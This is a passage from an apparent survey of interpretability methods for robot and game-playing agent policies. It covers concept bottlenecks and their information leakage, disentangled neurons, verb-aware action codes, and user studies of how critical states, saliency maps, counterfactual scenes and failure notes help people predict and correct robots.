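The concept-based agents scored at least as well as the deep agents on all nine games. However, people had removed concepts they considered unimportant and added rewards in some games. In Skiing, the agents reached human scores with this guidance but did worse than random play without it. The object lists were also nearly perfect, because software read them from the games' memory. When 5% of objects were missing and object positions had some error, a version that used a neural network instead of a tree learned about as well on every game except Kangaroo.

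Labels are harder to get outside such games. Standard training needs the concept values for every state the agent visits. In its experiments, *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) found that this took between 1 million and 15 million labelled states, while its own method used 300 to 5,000. The method alternates between learning concepts and learning to act, so that the labels cover situations only a better agent reaches. It also skips many near-identical frames and requests labels where several concept models disagree. If three of five models predict "door open" and two predict "door closed", the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

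With accurate labels, the agents earned nearly all the reward of agents trained on the true concept values in all five test games. In Pong and pole balancing, that was also the highest possible score, so the bottleneck barely reduced the reward there. With labels from GPT-4o, the agents reached 83% and 88% of the maximum in two simple grid worlds but less than 25% in the other games, which required exact positions or speeds. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may label such scenes better.

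Ye and colleagues also tested corrections. They corrupted the concept values, which lowered the reward, and then restored the concepts one by one. The reward rose as they restored more.

### When a value carries more than its name

Correcting a concept value works as intended only if the value carries no information beyond the concept itself. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses a network that must decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". If all ten digits are equally common, the true concept values determine the answer for 3s and 4s, but the network can only guess for the rest, so its best possible accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. However, the concept values the network produces are probabilities. An 8 might get 0.08 for "is a 3" and a 1 only 0.01, and the second part of the network can learn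 to use such differences to tell odd digits from even ones.

Leakage occurs when a model's concept values carry information beyond the concepts themselves. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as accuracy above the maximum that the true concepts allow. For example, if the true concepts allow at most 60% accuracy, a digit model that is right 75% of the time has a leakage of 15 percentage points. Correcting a concept in a model with leakage can make its answers worse, because the correction also erases the extra information.

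Leakage can occur even when concept predictions are accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model in which the value for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict that the person is male. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that leakage also occurs when the concepts are trained before the task, even if they are unrelated to the task. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round each concept's value to true or false before using it.

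*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by retraining models after giving each image the concept labels of a different image. The labels then contain no information about the image or the correct answer, so a model that still answers well must be getting information another way. In these tests, Label-free CBM leaked strongly, while the paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

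Leakage is possible in ConceptTree because its tree uses continuous values, with thresholds such as 0.578 and 0.29 instead of a uniform cut-off, and the skill loss trains those values to predict the next skill. In tests on recorded images, raising λ from 0 to 1 increased the coffee score from 44% to 80%, using trees of up to ten levels, but lowered the cola score from 90% to 75%. The improvement on coffee could come from better recognition of the concepts or from extra information in their values. Rounding the values before they reach the tree would help distinguish these two explanations.

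*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is often necessary. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales, for example, must either make mistakes or get the information elsewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training models to perform well when someone has set every concept to its correct value, and reports that models trained this way can use leaked information and still respond properly to corrections. People can't fully reconstruct such a model's reasoning, but Espinosa Zarlenga points out that this is true of any model with missing concepts.

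This is a good argument for tolerating leakage when the aim is performance. It is weaker when the aim is explanation, because leakage can hide the fact that a concept is missing. ConceptTree failed at the bread task when it had no information about the previous step, and an engineer could work out from the concept list what was missing. A leaky policy might have succeeded by encoding "already heated" in the value for "plate visible", but its decision path would then have shown a false reason. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats the amount of leakage as the degree to which a model's reasoning is hidden from the people overseeing it.

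### Separate neurons and meaningful movements

A policy without a bottleneck may still keep different properties in different neurons. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, measured this in small networks that balanced a pendulum, controlled a simulated running robot or steered a car in a simulator. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicted its activity from variables such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane. Each path through a tree, such as "right of centre and turning left", counted as one factor. Their most useful measure takes the neuron that carries the most information about a factor, subtracts the information carried by the next-best neuron, and divides by the factor's total uncertainty. If the two neurons carry 0.8 and 0.3 bits about a factor with 1 bit of uncertainty,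 the gap is 0.5. (The full formula also corrects for factors that overlap.)

In the driving task, neural circuit policies, a sparse design inspired by a worm's nervous system, had an average gap of 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.20 for five other designs. Larger gaps tended to go with shorter explanations, which an earlier study had found people understand faster. But even 0.39 is far from one neuron per factor. The factors also come from trees fitted to the same neurons, so a large gap means that different neurons respond to different factors, but a person might not divide the task into those factors.

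Other researchers apply human distinctions to the policy's output. Some VLAs choose movements from a learned vocabulary of codes, which developers usually train only to reproduce the original motion accurately. *Lost in Reconstruction* shows that training the codes this way discards information about verbs. In 27,271 recordings of a real arm, a classifier predicted the verb in the instruction better from the first and last images when it was also given the motion. Three common ways of converting motion into codes all lost some of this verb information, and stronger compression generally lost more.

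The paper's method, SALT, adds a second requirement when training the codes. A frozen language model has to reconstruct the instruction from them, and its errors adjust the codes:

L = L_motion + L_codebook + λ L_instruction

The first term measures errors in the reproduced motion, and the second keeps the encoder's output close to the available codes. After training, some codes matched particular actions. One was used for "flip" 98% of the time. Another covered both "turn" and "lever vertical to front", which describes a turning movement without using the word "turn". An engineer could therefore interpret some of the policy's outputs, but couldn't tell from the codes why the policy chose them.

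In 96 simulated runs per policy, a small VLA succeeded 71.9% of the time with SALT, 42.7% with codes trained only to reproduce motion, and 31.2% with FAST, a widely used alternative. The researchers don't claim to know why SALT helps. Making verbs easier to recover from the codes may explain only part of the 29-point gain over the motion-only codes, since a classifier's score for recovering them rose only from 37.3 to 39.1 out of 100.

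## Do explanations help people predict and correct a robot?

A decision tree over named concepts lets an engineer change one value and see the robot choose a different skill. To find out whether explanations also help people who didn't build the robot, researchers have to test them with those people. Their studies measure up to five outcomes: how satisfied people are with the explanation, how much they trust the robot, whether they can predict its next action, whether they can spot a bad policy, and whether their corrections improve the policy.

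An explanation can raise people's satisfaction and trust without helping them predict or correct the robot. Researchers usually measure satisfaction and trust with questionnaires, which people can answer without testing their beliefs about the robot. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) cites survey statements such as "I could tell what the robot had learned", which someone can agree with and still be wrong. People may even prefer explanations that teach them less. In pilot sessions for the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) noticed that participants often rated tests as more informative when the tests confirmed what they already believed.

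More trust in a policy is an improvement only if the policy is reliable enough to warrant it. Suppose a robot makes a mistake in 10 of 100 runs, and its supervisor stops 6 of those runs but also 30 of the 90 good ones. After a reassuring explanation, the supervisor stops 3 of the bad runs and 9 of the good ones. The supervisor now decides correctly in 84% of runs, up from 66%, but catches half as many mistakes.

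### Showing the moments that matter

A minute of watching a robot may reveal little, because at most moments several different movements would work equally well. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, instead show people the policy's critical states, where the choice of action matters most according to the policy's own value estimates. A state s is critical if

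max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where Q(s, a) is the Q-value of action a, the maximum and average run over all available actions, and t is a threshold. Here are two states for the robot with the soup:

| State | Move forward | Wait | Lower arm | Open gripper | Average | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper empty, high above the table | 90 | 88 | 89 | 89 | 89 | 1 |
| Holding the soup just short of the basket | 90 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 40 |

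With a threshold of 20, only the second state is critical. If the policy had not learned that dropping the soup is bad, its values there would be nearly equal and the summary would omit the state. The user would then have to notice that it was missing.

Huang and colleagues also give a version for policies without value estimates. It selects states where the policy's choice of action is least random, and works best when training has encouraged the policy to act randomly wherever the choice makes little difference. In a VLA trained by imitation, low randomness might only mean that all the demonstrators moved the same way.

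In the first study, 72 people recruited online judged policies for the video game Pong. The researchers made up the sets of critical states so that each contained at most one error. People trusted the policy significantly less when they saw it choose a wrong action. A missing critical state did not significantly lower their ratings, although it should have warned them that the policy might miss some balls. Almost half of the people who saw only correct behaviour still said they would take control in a critical state similar to one the policy had just handled well.

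The main study used two policies that steered a simulated car past slower traffic. They crashed about equally often, once every 700 and 640 time steps respectively, but the second failed in some simple situations that the first could handle. Sixty people saw either ten critical states of each policy, a minute of driving, or the policy's actions in random states. They then rated how likely they were to take control in various situations.

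People who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one, and the other two groups were not. Those who had seen the critical states also trusted the better policy more, but this difference was not significant. The test pooled seven traffic situations, so it doesn't establish that people would have intervened in the right ones. Seeing the critical states also made people less inclined to take control from either policy.

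### Adding saliency maps

*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) tested whether saliency maps improve such summaries. The 133 online participants watched short videos of three agents playing Pacman. One agent had trained on the ordinary game score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Each video showed five moments from a game, with a little play before and after each. The researchers chose the moments at random for some participants. For others, they picked varied moments where the gap in value between the best and second-best actions was largest.

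This rule gives the two soup states scores of 1 and 10, while the one Huang and colleagues used gives them 1 and 40. Huber and colleagues avoided comparisons with the worst action because the agents had barely tried some of the game's nine moves, so the lowest values could be arbitrary. The drawback is that a state with two equally good actions scores zero, even if every other action would be disastrous.

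Participants first picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, and the researchers scored their choices. Participants then chose the better player in each pair of agents, where they would be right half the time by guessing. The satisfaction ratings in the table are for the first task, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Video | Score for important objects | Better player chosen | Satisfaction |
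|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random moments with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Important moments with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

Without maps, showing important moments significantly improved performance on both tasks. Adding maps made no significant difference to either. The maps may have helped people describe the agents' strategies in their own words, but that result was not significant. People mentioned the maps in fewer than a third of the explanations they gave for their answers. In the comparison task, important moments helped people choose the better player without making them significantly more satisfied.

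Some people also misread the maps. In pilot sessions, several participants thought an agent was good because its attention covered many parts of the screen, when in fact it had not yet learned which parts mattered. The maps also looked much the same whichever action the researchers used them to explain. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) replaces the maps with a breakdown of the agent's expected reward by source.

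Saliency maps can help people detect a bad policy when the policy relies on the wrong part of the image. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a survey of 31 students who watched two agents play Breakout. The agents looked almost identical, but one relied on extra "hint" pixels in the image. With saliency maps, 58% of the students identified the agent with the more robust strategy, 26% chose the wrong one and 16% couldn't tell. Huber and colleagues report that two earlier studies found no clear advantage from maps for predicting an agent's next action, though in one of them, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people could match maps to the game scenes they came from.

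### Showing a scene where the robot would have succeeded

Summaries and maps leave it to the user to work out why a robot failed. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, give the example of a home robot that crashes when asked to fetch a glass mug, because it trained only on ceramic and metal ones. The user might blame the coffee table it hit. Their method instead shows the user a counterfactual, an altered version of the scene in which the same policy succeeds:

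1. The user demonstrates the right behaviour once in the scene where the robot failed.
2. An image editor changes the colour, shape or presence of objects, and the policy runs on each altered scene.
3. The method picks the scene with the fewest changes in which every action of the policy is close to the demonstrated one.
4. The user compares the failed and successful runs and says whether the changed property should matter.
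5. If it shouldn't, the method copies the demonstration with every possible value of that property and retrains the policy on the copies.

If the robot succeeds with a ceramic mug, the user can say that the material is irrelevant, unless they want only ceramic mugs. In one test environment, objects came in 81 colours, so a single demonstration and the answer "colour doesn't matter" could produce 81 training examples.

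In a pilot, none of the five participants could name the cause of a failure better than chance from watching the robot. In the main study, 20 people each diagnosed 12 failures across three simulated environments, including a tabletop robot arm. They were significantly more accurate in all three with the counterfactuals. However, everyone had already answered once without them, so a second look could explain part of the improvement.

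When the changed property did matter for the task, people recognised this 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, retraining on their answers would have taught the robot to ignore a relevant property. Even so, policies retrained with feedback at this level of accuracy learned from fewer demonstrations than policies retrained on random variations. The researchers simulated the retraining step from the participants' accuracy rates, using demonstrations that did not come from the participants.

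This is the most direct evidence that an explanation can improve people's corrections. The explanation is reliable in one respect, because the method has run the policy on the altered scene. But the method needs an image editor and a list of properties to try. It also reuses the demonstrated movements, so it suits only properties that shouldn't change the movement. It could not repair the policy that dropped the soup when the basket moved five centimetres, because the arm has to move differently for each basket position. The study counted a moved object as a failure with no valid counterfactual.

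### Newer studies and VLAs

More recent work hasn't found a reliable way to help people predict robots. Narayan taught 39 people the behaviour of two simple grid-world robots through examples and practice questions. One group only predicted the robot's path, a second also explained their predictions, and a third corrected a wrong path and explained the error. Narayan's thesis concludes that explaining and correcting errors improved people's memory of the policy, but no difference between the groups was statistically significant, either immediately or when 30 of the participants returned a day or so later.

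In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people what a simulated agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed. The agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker interfered with its actions. Some participants saw estimates of reward and risk at dangerous moments, some saw a graph summarising the whole policy, and some saw both.

| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agent | Correct answers, agent with a safety mechanism |
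|---|---|---|
| Estimates at dangerous moments | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph of the policy | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Both | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Adding the estimates to the graph made no difference for the unprotected agent, which is the one people most need to understand. Every group saw some explanation along with the videos, so the study can't show how much any explanation adds to the videos alone.

The same study shows that prediction, detection and confidence don't always go together. In one group of 30, people answered 74% of the questions about the protected agent correctly, but only 40% of them could say which of two agents was safer, fewer than expected from guessing. The reported share of high-confidence choices was 53% in that group, but only 45% in another group where 90% chose the safer agent.

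None of the studies of VLA internals described here tested whether their explanations help users predict or correct a robot. They evaluated probes, neurons and SAE features by their accuracy or their effects on the robot. The closest test of correction was Zawalski and colleagues' experiment with human comments, which measured how much the comments helped but not whether it helped to read the robot's reasoning first. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) was originally meant to test whether a policy's predicted video helps reveal an approaching mistake. The researchers had planned to use human annotators but replaced them with two vision-language models, whose labels were too unreliable to support a conclusion.

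*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an explanation that a user could read. Its system, MIND, names SAE features from a fixed list of concepts and keeps only the names that still fit on new runs. It raises an alarm when the features' activity departs from that of successful runs, and a language model turns the features that contributed most into a short note. If the gripper closes short of a bowl, for example, the note might give the cause as a decision to close too early rather than an error in locating the bowl, which would need a different correction.

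The notes usually matched the record of active features, but they gave the correct failure type for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and a third of π0.5 failures. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well. The main experiments checked the notes against simulator labels and recorded attempts but did not test them on users.

### Persuasive explanations and different users

Overreliance means accepting a robot's action when one should have stepped in. Well-written notes from MIND could encourage it, because only a third of them are correct and readers can't tell which. The critical states in the driving study carry a similar risk, since they made people less inclined to take over from either policy. Expertise doesn't fully protect against overreliance, since Atrey and colleagues found untested claims in research papers.

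To detect overreliance, a study has to include bad policies and wrong explanations, and count missed mistakes separately from needless interruptions. In the Pong study, people reacted most strongly to seeing the policy choose a wrong action, so a summary that includes mistakes may calibrate trust better than one that shows only successes.

Engineers can test an explanation before relying on it, so they can use a less reliable one. Saliency maps may also suit them better. Among the participants in the Pacman study who had studied or researched AI, those with maps chose the better player more often than those without, but each group had only four or five such people. Engineers still need to check what a feature does before using it for a correction. When Ahmed and colleagues amplified a feature in π0.5 named for movement in one direction, the arm moved in that direction in 6% of steps, down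 from 36%.

Someone standing beside the robot has a few seconds to decide whether to intervene and is often busy with something else. Habibian and colleagues cite evidence that more detailed feedback can make people more aware of what a robot is doing but also increases their mental workload. One system they describe uses augmented reality to show what the robot has learned and vibrating wristbands to get the person's attention. Teams performed better with both than with either alone.

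A timely warning may help this person more than a diagnosis. When a real arm running π0.5 had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, one version of MIND's alarm caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, with one false alarm. The main version could not be distinguished from guessing on these few attempts. The written note named the right failure in three of the eight cases the researchers could score. Its most common error was to confuse a lid the robot had never grasped with one it had failed to put down.
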